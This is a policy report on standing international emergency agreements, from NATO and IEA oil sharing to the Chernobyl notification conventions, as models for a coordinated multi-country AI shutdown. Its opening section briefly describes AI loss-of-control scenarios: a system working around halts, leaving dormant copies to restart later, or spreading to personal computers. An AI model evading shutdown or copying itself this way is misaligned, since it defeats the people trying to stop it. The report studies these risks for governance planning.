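# Standing emergency agreements as models for a coordinated AI shutdown

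## Why joint action is slow and what can be agreed beforehand

A standing agreement sets out, before an emergency, what each government must or may do when one occurs. Governments have such agreements for armed attack, oil shortages, nuclear accidents and epidemics, but have only begun to build them for artificial intelligence (AI). The emergency considered here is a dangerous AI system running in data centers in several countries, where a government that stops it at home leaves it running abroad.

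An AI system is software, so it can run in several countries at once. Its core is a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run a copy. Companies can turn off individual servers, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but the strongest systems run across many machines, and no single control shuts them all down. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers counted 225 cloud regions worldwide, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centers. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had the specialised chips that AI needs, and 24 of those countries had the equipment to train AI as well as run it.

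In a coordinated shutdown, several host states (countries with computers on their territory that run or train an AI system) stop that system at about the same time. A host state that acts a day later than the others could undo their work. The legal scholar Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and that a capable system may work around attempts to halt it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, raises the possibility that a contained system leaves dormant copies on other devices and starts again once the controls are relaxed.

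A mild version of the problem has already occurred. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented to them. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, France widened one, and xAI blocked the images only in countries where they were illegal. Users elsewhere kept making them. The bans cut off users but did not shut down the computers running Grok, so the case is better evidence that national orders take effect only within a country's borders than of what a shutdown would involve.

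One government can sometimes shut down a system by itself, provided that the company running it obeys and still controls every copy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a US order of June 2026 led the company to disable two of its models for every customer. A state can also claim authority over its own companies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. That gives the US government a lot of leverage, but the estimate is rough. It uses investment value, some of it for sites that were only planned, as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator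 for 53% of the projects. Host states have to act together to shut down whatever one cooperative home government cannot reach.

### Five intervals

Writers on AI emergencies tend to borrow their steps from computer security. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence that suits an organisation with a single chain of command. When states act together, a warning also has to pass between them, and several governments have to decide what to do. It is therefore more useful to divide the delay into five intervals, each controlled by different people: detection, notification, assessment, decision and execution.

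Detection runs from the moment the system begins to behave dangerously until somebody notices. The developer and the data center operators control how long this takes, and sometimes the victim does, as when the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion in July 2026 four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A treaty cannot speed up detection during an emergency, but governments can agree to pay for monitoring in the years before one.

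Notification is the official warning from one state to another, or to an international body, and the interval lasts until the other host states have received it. A company usually knows before its government does. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly report them to a government agency. The government may then have reasons to withhold the information. The Soviet government did so for more than two days after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. A treaty can shorten this interval without requiring much of states, since a warning commits nobody to anything else, but it cannot force an embarrassed government to be honest.

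Assessment runs from the warning to the determination, which is the formal finding by a named person or body that a trigger is present. A trigger is the condition that brings a duty or power in a standing agreement into effect. During assessment, control is split between whoever holds the evidence and whoever has the right to make the finding.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how escalation criteria can fail. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Five came out as needing international coordination, two as worth an alert, and three dropped out. The one incident chosen to represent loss of control, a case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, produced only an alert. The sample is small and the team was testing its own criteria, but its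 explanation is plausible: a trigger depends on agreed definitions, and those definitions depend on data that someone holds, so a threshold that requires data nobody has will never be met.

One proposed remedy is to copy the international health rules, under which a state must report even a single case of smallpox. The equivalent list for AI would cover theft of a model's weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a list shortens assessment because states don't have to argue about how severe a listed event is, though they may still disagree about whether it has happened. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A Chinese finding under that plan would not bind the United States or any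 other country.

The decision stage runs from the determination until the last host state has ordered the stop. Presidents, ministers and cabinets control it under their own national laws, which contain few rules on stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in seven. None contained a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. He notes that the United States has no federal statute on who may order a running AI system to halt. A government could therefore promise a shutdown by treaty and then find that it has no domestic power to order one. Once that gap is closed, an advance agreement can help most at this stage, because most of the time is spent with people waiting for one another.

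Execution lasts from the order until the computers stop. The operators control it, and its difficulty depends almost entirely on where the system is. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), shutting down an AI system that exists only in data centers is technically fairly simple if the authorities know where the hardware is. If copies have spread to personal computers, finding them could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Governments can prepare by registering data centers and tracking chip shipments. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to tracking shipments, but there are no working prototypes yet of chips that report their own location.

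It is unclear whether legal or technical delays are the main obstacle. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and retained 1,213 of them. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on its own through software tools. A coordinated shutdown would most likely involve an agentic system, so a treaty alone may not be enough. But few of these incidents resembled an emergency between governments, and the coding relied on AI models.

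Officials cannot remove every delay by agreeing in advance. Gruetzemacher thinks that certain kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and for accidental ones he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an interruption may itself create a greater hazard where essential services depend on the system. A minister who fears this will hesitate even if the treaty is clear.

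For a coordinated shutdown the intervals add up in a particular way. Detection happens once. After it, each host state goes through its own notification, assessment, decision and execution, and the shutdown is complete only when the slowest has finished:

total delay = detection + the largest sum, over all host states, of (notification + assessment + decision + execution)

Suppose that three host states need 6, 10 and 60 hours after detection to act, so joint action takes 60 hours. An agreement that caps the slowest state at 12 hours saves 48 hours, while one that cuts the fastest from 6 hours to 1 saves none. An agreement's effect on the most reluctant or least prepared participant is therefore what counts, and average response times are a poor guide to it. The timeline of each emergency below, from the first alarms of the Cold War to the AI incidents of 2026, is divided into these same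 five intervals.

### The rungs of advance commitment

In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. The first requires states to warn each other of radioactive releases that could affect safety across a border, and the second lets them ask each other for help.

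The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to watch for outbreaks that could spread internationally and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). They also let the WHO's Director-General declare a public health emergency of international concern, which alerts all countries at once.

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 is the basis of NATO, a military alliance whose members regard an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO decides by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member objects.

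Commitments like these differ in how much they leave for the day itself. Seven rungs cover the range, roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. A duty to warn. A state where a nuclear accident occurs must "forthwith notify" others, in the treaty text that the United Nations (1986) published.
2. A duty to consult. NATO members must talk when any one of them believes that its security is under threat.
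3. A power to declare an emergency. The WHO's Director-General can declare one even if the country with the outbreak disagrees.
4. Recommended measures. After such a declaration the Director-General advises governments on matters such as travel and trade, and they may ignore the advice.
5. Deemed consent. Under some ship-boarding agreements with the United States, a country that does not answer a request to board one of its ships within a few hours counts as having agreed.
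6. Pre-delegated authority. A government gives an air-defence commander permission in advance to order fire on a hijacked airliner if no minister can decide in time.
7. Action unless a vote stops it, or a reverse vote. Under a 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, United Nations sanctions would return thirty days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

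A duty to warn speeds up only notification. A duty to consult makes governments start deciding sooner but sets no deadline for the decision. The power to declare an emergency shortens assessment, because one person can make the determination while governments are still arguing. Recommended measures then save each government from designing its own response, without obliging it to adopt one. Only the last three rungs deal with a participant that stalls. Deemed consent limits how long the others must wait. Under a reverse vote, the action goes ahead unless participants vote to stop it, so a single objector can no longer block it, and a single participant might even be able to block the attempt to stop it. Even a strong rung can be slow, as with the thirty days in the Iran example.

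Pre-delegated authority saves the most time because it removes nearly all the delay in deciding, but people who are allowed to act may still fail to. Perez's simplest example is the stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without asking. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Perez also notes the opposite failure, in which someone presses the button without cause and the sudden halt injures riders. Governments face the same two risks with much more at stake, which is presumably why they have delegated the most authority where a mistake does little harm. Boarding the wrong ship delays it by some hours, whereas shutting down the wrong AI system could also take down banks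 and hospitals. Governments are unlikely to give up their right to refuse an AI shutdown unless a mistaken one would do little harm and could be reversed quickly.

### A ready draft and an agreement in force

"Pre-negotiated" is used for two different things. It can describe a text that experts or diplomats have drafted in advance but no state has yet accepted as binding, or an agreement already in force, with a trigger for the emergency it describes.

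An agreement drafted in advance saves drafting time, and some negotiation if governments helped write it. When the emergency comes, governments must still agree to it, sign it and bring it into force. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends such drafts for AI and cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the ozone treaty to a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree. The draft did nothing to make them willing, but it let them move faster once they were.

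An agreement can take weeks to enter into force even after enough states have consented to it. The early-notification convention needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave it on the day the convention opened for signature, 26 September 1986. It still did not take effect until 27 October, because its terms required a thirty-day wait. That is quick for a treaty but far too slow to deal with an AI system that can copy itself overnight. Governments could avoid this delay by applying the text provisionally from signature, but the domestic law of some countries does not allow that.

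If an agreement is already in force, none of this has to be done during the emergency. Members only have to determine that the trigger is present and settle whatever the agreement leaves open. How much the agreement commits them to therefore matters as much as its legal status. NATO's duty to consult has been in force since 1949, but a consultation under it can still last as long as the slowest member likes. With a deemed-consent clause, members would know on the first day when the waiting ends.

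## 1949–1985: NATO consultation and the oil-sharing trigger

### What the North Atlantic Treaty settles in advance

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, and two of its articles deal with emergencies. Article 4, in NATO's text of *The North Atlantic Treaty*, commits members to consult "whenever, in the opinion of any of them", the territory, independence or security of a member is under threat. One government can therefore start a consultation without proving the threat, and the others cannot vote its request down. It may even ask on behalf of an ally that would rather not raise the matter. But the consultation does not have to lead to any decision or action.

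Article 5, the pledge of mutual defence, covers armed attacks in Europe or North America. Each ally promises to help the victim "forthwith" by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. An ally could send troops or only supplies and claim to have kept its word. The drafters let each ally decide because American senators would not accept a treaty that took the country to war without Congress's approval.

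The treaty does not specify who determines that an attack has occurred. In practice, the North Atlantic Council, where every ally has a seat, does so. According to *NATO's Response to Aggression*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA, all 32 members must agree that the attack happened and that it warrants a response. Each then decides for itself what to contribute. Neither article requires a specific joint action, and the allies have invoked Article 5 only once, in 2001.

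The treaty also contains almost no rules on how the allies make decisions. It requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member, and the allies rely on custom for everything else. According to the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016), consensus has been the sole basis for NATO's decisions since 1949, although the treaty does not mention it directly. Consensus is a little weaker than unanimity. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* explains that governments do not cast votes, so one that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by keeping quiet. During the Kosovo war of 1999, everyone knew that Greece disliked the decision to fight Serbia, but it did not object, so the alliance could act.

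The silence procedure applies the same idea in writing. The Secretary General, or the chair of a committee, sends every ally a draft decision with a deadline. Governments that support the draft or can accept it do nothing, and if none objects by the deadline, it becomes NATO's decision. If a government objects in time, which diplomats call breaking silence, the draft fails, and the chair has to consult again and look for wording the objector will accept. NATO does not usually disclose who objected, and the Secretary General cannot overrule an objection.

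This procedure saves time with governments that are slow, distracted or embarrassed, but not with those that are opposed. A government that acquiesces without voting can save face at home, as the article *To Protect the Pledge* points out, and that makes consensus more likely. In a coordinated shutdown, the procedure would help with a host state that hesitated to put its name to the order, but not with one that wanted to keep its system running.

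### Suez and the limits of consultation

Article 4 works only if a member raises the matter, and the members who know most may prefer not to. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, Britain and France spent three months preparing to take it back by force. They eventually made a secret plan with Israel and attacked at the end of October without consulting the Council. Their NATO allies knew about the dispute but not the plan.

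NATO's *Report of the Committee of Three* recounts that in 1956 the allies set up a committee of three foreign ministers, Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway, to improve cooperation in non-military fields. When the "Three Wise Men" reported that December, they dealt mainly with consultation. They asked governments to tell the Council early about anything that would significantly affect the alliance. Governments were also to consult before settling on a firm policy, unless that was obviously impossible, and to take their allies' views into account, although each kept the right to decide.

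Some ministers wanted to go further than the report. *Time* reported that Heinrich von Brentano of West Germany suggested amending the treaty to make consultation compulsory. Christian Pineau of France, whose government had just concealed the Suez plan, wanted consultation to cover all foreign policy. The Council approved the milder report. Hansard's *Council Meeting* records the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, telling Parliament that consultation would be obviously impossible in some emergencies and that national governments bore the ultimate responsibility for their own interests.

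The exception for urgent cases would not have excused Suez, since Britain and France had three months to consult. The exception is weak because the government about to act also judges whether there is time to consult. Early warning does not guarantee an answer either. When the United States and Britain told their allies in 1958 that they intended to send troops to Lebanon and Jordan, several expressed no opinion.

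### Nuclear weapons and air defence

The same exception appeared again in decisions about using nuclear weapons. By the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in several European countries, and an American president could order their use on European soil. The allies wanted a say in that decision, but they also feared that Washington might take the weapons away. According to *Nuclear Arms*, an April 1962 report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the guidelines then under negotiation were to give the allies some control over the American weapons committed to NATO and a guarantee against unilateral cuts.

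Dirk Stikker, the Secretary General, had presented a special report on defence policy to the Council that month, according to NATO's history of its Nuclear Planning Group. Ministers approved the guidelines in Athens in May. NATO's public communiqué (1962) mentions them only in general terms. The United States and Britain promised to keep nuclear weapons available for the alliance, to share information about them, and to consult the Council before using them anywhere in the world, "time and circumstances permitting".

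The Athens guidelines improved on Article 4 by setting out in advance roughly how much discussion each kind of attack would allow. Nobody expected time for a meeting after an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, but the allies would consult if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces or a few nuclear weapons. Whoever held the weapons still judged whether there was time to consult. Stikker's idea of a small group with political control over the weapons assigned to NATO attracted little interest. The allies have never had to consult under these rules in a war, so nobody knows how long it would take.

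In air defence, governments went further and gave up prior consultation. Since the early 1960s NATO has run a joint system of radars and fighter aircraft, in peacetime as well as in war, under its Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer. Member states own the aircraft and employ the pilots. When an unidentified aircraft approaches and does not answer the radio, a duty officer in a regional operations centre can, without first consulting a minister, order fighters to take off, intercept and identify it, and escort it away.

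Under this pre-delegated authority, the commander's officers may send up fighters freely, but pilots have much less freedom to shoot and must follow rules of engagement that governments have approved in advance. The decision to shoot down a hijacked airliner generally stays with the government of the country it is flying over, which may have delegated that decision to a named minister or commander.

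Governments have good reasons to accept this arrangement even though they insist on consultation elsewhere. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour would travel 225 kilometres during a 15-minute discussion, far enough to cross some member states. The trigger is easy to check because the aircraft is either on the radar and answering or it is not. Most interceptions turn out to be harmless, and the fighters return to base. Small countries also gain protection that they could not provide alone.

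### The oil-sharing agreement of 1974

Oil importers tried something NATO never had, an agreement under which joint action starts by default. In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States and some other countries. The industrial countries could have responded together through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but that required unanimity, which they lacked. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which grew out of this failure, states in its official history that opposition within the OECD made an effective response impossible.

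Sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in Paris on 18 November 1974. The Swedish government's official copy, *Avtal om ett internationellt energiprogram* (1974), shows that the agreement entered into force for Sweden only on 19 January 1976. Signatories applied it provisionally from the start, as far as their own laws allowed.

Each member promised to hold emergency reserves, at first worth 60 days of net oil imports and from 1980 worth 90. If the group lost 7% of its supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7%, and by 10% if the loss reached 12%. A formula then divided up the remaining oil, so ministers would not have to negotiate the cuts or the shares during a crisis. If the members normally used 10,000 units of oil a day and lost 900, the 7% cut would cover 700 of those and reserves would cover the other 200, with each country drawing on its reserves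 in proportion to its imports. A country that imported all of its usual 2,000 units and now received 1,700 would have a right to 1,793, so the others would owe it 93. A country that normally used 6,000, produced more than half of them itself and still had 5,625 would have a right to 5,497 and would have to give up 128.

A single country could also call for help if its own shortfall exceeded 7%. It had to absorb the first 7% itself, and the other members shared the rest of its loss. The IEA called this the selective trigger, to distinguish it from the general trigger for the whole group.

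Under Article 19, the IEA's Secretariat, which had a staff of 126 international civil servants in 1981, had to make a finding whenever a loss of the required size had occurred or could "reasonably be expected to occur". A committee of member governments then had 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, had to meet within 48 hours of receiving the report. Unless the Board voted within a further 48 hours to stop or change the measures, the finding stood and members had fifteen days to carry them out. The IEA's history puts the process at 24 days in the worst case, so checking and deciding could take about nine days. Oil would have taken some weeks to reach the countries that were short.

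Opponents could block the measures only through a reverse vote, which required about three quarters of the member countries, with at least 60% of the voting power. With the 1994 membership, neither the United States alone nor all the countries of the European Union together could have done so. The founders wanted the first step to be administrative because they expected politics to interfere just when the system had to work. The Board could also act on the first day if everybody agreed.

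### Sweden's request in 1979

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during its revolution. The disruption was obvious immediately, but assessing it took until about March. The Secretariat collected emergency data from oil companies and governments and concluded that the group as a whole had lost less than 7%, though some members had lost more. On 1 and 2 March 1979 the Governing Board agreed that members would together cut their demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5% of consumption. Members regarded this as a political undertaking, not a legal one. The Board also did not divide the target among countries, which made it hard to hold any of them to account. In October it was still urging them to reach the target by the end of the year.

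In May, Sweden, with a shortfall above 7%, formally asked the Board to activate the selective trigger. The Board found too little support for sharing and asked the Secretariat to look into the case and consult the oil companies. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, a drop in Soviet deliveries, technical problems and Sweden's own price controls, which made the country a poor place to sell oil. In June, several large oil companies said they were willing to consider helping. The shortage eased soon afterwards, and the Board took no formal action. Twenty years after the agreement, Sweden's was still the only formal request a member had made.

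The reverse vote protects only findings that the Secretariat has already made, and here it had made none. Sweden had to persuade the Board to act, so the burden fell on those who wanted sharing instead of those who opposed it. An agreement can make blocking almost impossible and still stall before a finding is made.

Refusing Sweden was probably reasonable, since Sweden could fix part of the problem by raising its price ceiling. But the case made the trigger less automatic, because it came to require a judgement about a shortage's causes as well as a numerical threshold. In June 1980 the IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to member governments at the Board's request to set out which shortages counted. The letter included those caused by producers' export cuts, war or major natural disasters, and excluded those caused by strikes or ordinary market fluctuations and any that would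 soon end. The Board later added the letter to its operating manual.

The 7% trigger was hard to measure reliably. An IEA analysis in 1980 found that monthly forecasts had overstated the available supply by 4.2% on average over the previous year, and at worst by 9.5%. With such errors, a 7% loss could easily look like 3%. *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* (*Oil & Gas Journal*, 1990) still complained that the trigger had always seemed arbitrary and too loosely measured.

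Another flaw was that the trigger measured lost supply, while most of the damage came through higher prices. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put the rise in world oil prices after the Iranian crisis at 160%, although the group never lost 7% of its supply. The founders had prepared for an embargo that would leave some countries without oil, but the crisis brought a smaller shortage in which frightened buyers bid against each other.

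GAO doubted that the system would have worked even if the Board had activated it. The IEA rehearsed it in 1976, 1978 and 1980, but the exercises moved no oil and did not cover what price the recipient would pay. The US Departments of Energy and Justice argued that the 1980 test had shown the system was workable, but GAO disagreed. The lawyers were also unsure whether the law covered anything less formal, because Congress had authorised American participation on the assumption that sharing would begin only at a 7% shortage. That authority would lapse on 30 June 1985 unless Congress extended it, according to a later GAO report.

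### What replaced automatic sharing

When Iraq and Iran went to war in the autumn of 1980, the market lost about 4 million barrels a day, and governments improvised a response. The Governing Board met urgently in October, and members agreed to press companies to draw down their stocks and avoid abnormal purchases. Prices kept rising, and in December ministers allowed countries in difficulty to let their reserves fall below 90 days. One of their stated aims was to keep any member from being able to justify using the selective trigger. The worst was over by January 1981, though it is hard to say how much credit the IEA deserves. Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, who studied the episode for the Royal Institute of International Affairs, thought that companies would probably have drawn down their stocks anyway, since business was slack and interest rates were high, but that government encouragement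 helped.

The Board turned these improvisations into standing procedure. Under its decision of December 1981, the executive director starts consultations when supply is disrupted, and the Board must meet promptly if serious economic damage is likely. It then chooses from a list of measures that members have discussed in advance but are not bound to adopt. A second decision, in July 1984, emphasized releasing stocks early and set no percentage threshold. The Board's chairman calls a meeting when he judges that the world is losing, or about to lose, a significant amount of oil. Countries willing to contribute then decide together how much each will release.

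Members thus kept the reserves, data and standing Board from the 1974 agreement but stopped relying on the automatic start. They could now respond to supply losses below 7% and aim at prices, but governments again had to decide whether to act in each crisis. Later practice followed the same pattern. According to IEA (2011), the agency's staff assess a disruption, the executive director consults the Governing Board, and the Board's senior officials from member countries take the major decisions. The sharing rules remained in the treaty as a last resort. The IEA's history suggests that their existence may have deterred producers from cutting off supplies, but says nobody can verify this.

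## 1986: Chernobyl and the nuclear accident conventions

### Sixty-eight hours

When reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, no worldwide treaty required governments to tell each other about nuclear accidents.

| Moscow time | Event | Hours after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 01:23 | Reactor 4 explodes | 0 |
| 27 April, 14:00 | Evacuation of the town of Pripyat begins | about 37 |
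| 28 April, about 09:00 | Radiation alarm at Forsmark, Sweden | about 56 |
| 28 April, 21:00 | Soviet television announces the accident | about 68 |

The plant's operators noticed the explosion at once, but managers kept reporting for hours that the reactor itself was intact. A government commission arrived from Moscow that evening. The next afternoon, buses evacuated the roughly 49,000 people of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but the Soviet government had not told any other country about the accident.

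Sweden learned of the accident from its own instruments. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Readings from elsewhere in Sweden and the wind direction then pointed to the Soviet Union, but officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, a newsreader on Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that the authorities were helping those affected.

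Of the five intervals, notification accounts for most of this delay. Detection took minutes. The Soviet authorities knew enough to evacuate a town after 37 hours, but they waited another 31 to announce the accident, and then did so in a broadcast instead of warning the affected governments directly. Each of those governments still had to assess the danger and decide what to do on its own. A Swiss expert complained that summer that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently.

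The damaged reactor went on releasing large amounts of radioactive material for about ten days. An earlier warning would have given governments in northern Europe about a day to start testing milk and keep cows indoors before the cloud arrived, though it would not have shortened the release.

### Guidelines written before the accident

Governments could adopt two treaties within five months of the accident because much of the wording already existed. The United States had made a proposal in 1981, but other countries were not ready for binding conventions. In a 1982 IAEA questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries indicated that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone, but the agency issued only non-binding guidelines.

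The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) cover how one country asks another for help and the terms on which the helpers come. They began with a resolution by the agency's Board of Governors on 24 February 1982. Experts met that June to study the problem, and another group wrote the text in April 1983.

A companion document, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321), deals with warnings. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, met to work on it in May 1984, and the agency published it in January 1985. Soviet experts had therefore helped write advice on warning neighbours less than two years before Chernobyl.

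INFCIRC/321 recommends that states report any actual or potential release of radioactive material that might cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance". It also offers a more practical test. Plants have emergency plans that sort accidents into categories, and authorities plan protective measures for a zone around each plant. If the plan requires the plant to alert off-site authorities, and the zone extends into a neighbouring country, that country should be told immediately. Officials could apply this test within minutes, because they would only need to check the accident's category and whether the zone crosses the border.

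The guidelines would not have helped Sweden. Planning zones extend a few tens of kilometres at most, and the nearest foreign border was hundreds of kilometres from Chernobyl. The experts had in mind plants near a border, and they intended the guidelines for neighbouring countries that wanted to make their own arrangements.

### Four weeks in Vienna

The accident gave governments the political will to negotiate. Early in May 1986, Australia proposed negotiating agreements on notification and on assistance, and West Germany pressed for special meetings of the IAEA. On 21 May the Board decided to convene a group of government experts, and the secretariat prepared working drafts. Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, chaired by the Dutch ambassador, L.H.J.B. van Gorkom.

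They adopted both texts by consensus. The Board sent them to a special session of the General Conference, which includes all member states, and the Conference adopted them on 26 September. Agreeing the texts took 86 days from the Board's decision, compared with almost three years for the guidelines.

Besides having a ready text, the experts could work this quickly because the conventions required little of governments. Brazil's expert was pleased that they had no financial implications, and the Belgian and American experts made clear that they did not want the IAEA to need more money. States could opt out of the provisions on immunities, liability and courts. Most importantly, the experts left out or softened whatever they could not agree on.

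The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the record of the experts' last meeting, where many of them stated their regrets. They had disagreed about whether to include nuclear weapons, how serious an accident had to be, who would judge that, and who would pay for damage done by those sent to help. Smaller proposals were also dropped. Argentina regretted losing an article under which affected countries would have reported the contamination they measured, so that others could track the radioactive cloud. Iran wanted the notification treaty to encourage neighbours to plan together for emergencies, since a warning is of little use to a country without a plan. Iran withdrew the idea after the American expert objected.

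### The Early Notification Convention

The treaty has seventeen articles, which the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces in full.

Article 1 lists the facilities and activities the treaty covers: nuclear reactors "wherever located", which includes those on warships and satellites; fuel-cycle plants; radioactive waste facilities; the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste; and radioisotopes used in medicine, industry, farming and research or to power spacecraft. The treaty applies if an accident involving any of these releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The wording about safety significance comes from the 1985 guidelines, and neither document defines it. The experts from Switzerland,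 Portugal and Canada accepted the text but asked for a definition, and Austria's hoped that governments would agree on one soon after adoption.

Under Article 2, the state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that are or may be physically affected. The notification must include the accident's nature, time and location, and further information must follow "promptly". Article 2 sets no deadline in hours for either step, whereas the 1974 oil-sharing agreement set 48-hour limits for its committees.

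Article 3 was a compromise that made agreement on the rest of the convention possible. Most delegations wanted the duty to notify to cover accidents with nuclear weapons and weapons tests, but two of the five nuclear-weapon states resisted. At the last meeting, the American expert disclosed that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose including them, even implicitly. Under the article's single sentence, states "may" also notify others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover.

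India's expert remarked that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have almost nothing to report. All five nuclear-weapon states then promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily. In declarations attached to the IAEA convention, India said that it had ratified only in view of these promises, and Egypt said that it interpreted the treaty in light of them. Britain repeated in 1990 that it would in practice give notice of accidents at military facilities or with military equipment. Governments negotiating about AI will probably face the same problem, since military systems are the ones they will least want to discuss.

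Article 4 requires the IAEA to relay any notification immediately to all parties, all its own members, any other country that may be affected, and relevant international organisations. The accident state can therefore reach all of them with one message, including governments with which it has no diplomatic relations. The agency also supplies follow-up data on request, but only to parties, members and international organisations. Argentina's expert noted that a country outside both the treaty and the agency would learn of the accident but would have no right to the details it needed to protect its people.

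The IAEA relays only what the accident state sends it. The treaty does not let the agency issue a warning on its own authority, demand an explanation or send inspectors.

Those details are the subject of Article 5, which closely follows the list in the 1985 guidelines. The notifying state sends whatever it then has on:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the cause, and how the accident may develop;
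- the amount, composition and height of the release, and how it is likely to behave over time;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- measurements from the surroundings;
- the protective measures that the state has taken or plans to take outside the plant.

The notifying state must update these data at intervals and may mark them as confidential. The list saves time because recipients do not have to work out what to ask and the sender does not have to decide what to report. Under Article 6, the notifying state should also answer further questions promptly, as far as reasonably practicable.

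Article 7 requires every party to name the authority that sends and receives warnings and to keep a contact point open around the clock. The IAEA maintains the list and its own contact point. On 28 April 1986, before the convention existed, Swedish diplomats had to ask around Moscow for someone who would admit knowing about an accident. The 1985 guidelines recommend procedures for verifying a warning, frequent tests of the lines, and advance agreement on which language to use. The treaty omits these measures, but the IAEA later covered the practical side in a manual on emergency communication.

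The remaining articles deal mostly with the treaty's relation to other agreements and with legal procedures. Under Article 8, a country with no nuclear activities can get help with a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state outside the treaty. Article 9 invites parties to make closer arrangements with each other. Sweden's expert expected these arrangements to contain the well-defined trigger levels that the convention lacks.

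Under Article 11, a dispute that the parties cannot settle within a year may go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless a party has opted out. China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all opted out. The treaty sets no penalty for a late warning, so a government that hides an accident risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

Article 13 lets a state apply the convention provisionally from the day it signs, before its parliament has ratified it. This mattered because ratification was often slow. Britain, West Germany, Greece and the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Belarus chose provisional application on 26 September 1986, a month before the treaty entered into force. Britain did not ratify until 1990, and the Netherlands applied the treaty provisionally for nearly five years. North Korea also announced provisional application and has never ratified.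 The IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions* (1986), a note by the Director General, appeared within a week of the signing.

### Who decides that the trigger is met

The state that has had the accident decides whether it has to be reported. The treaty does not say so outright, but it places the duty on that state alone and gives no one else the power to decide. The Dutch expert explained that the state has discretion, at least at first, to judge whether the release is significant for safety and how likely it is to affect another country. Italy's expert objected to this discretion and would not join the consensus on the treaty's scope. When Italy ratified the treaty in 1990, it declared that states should report every accident, even one with purely domestic effects.

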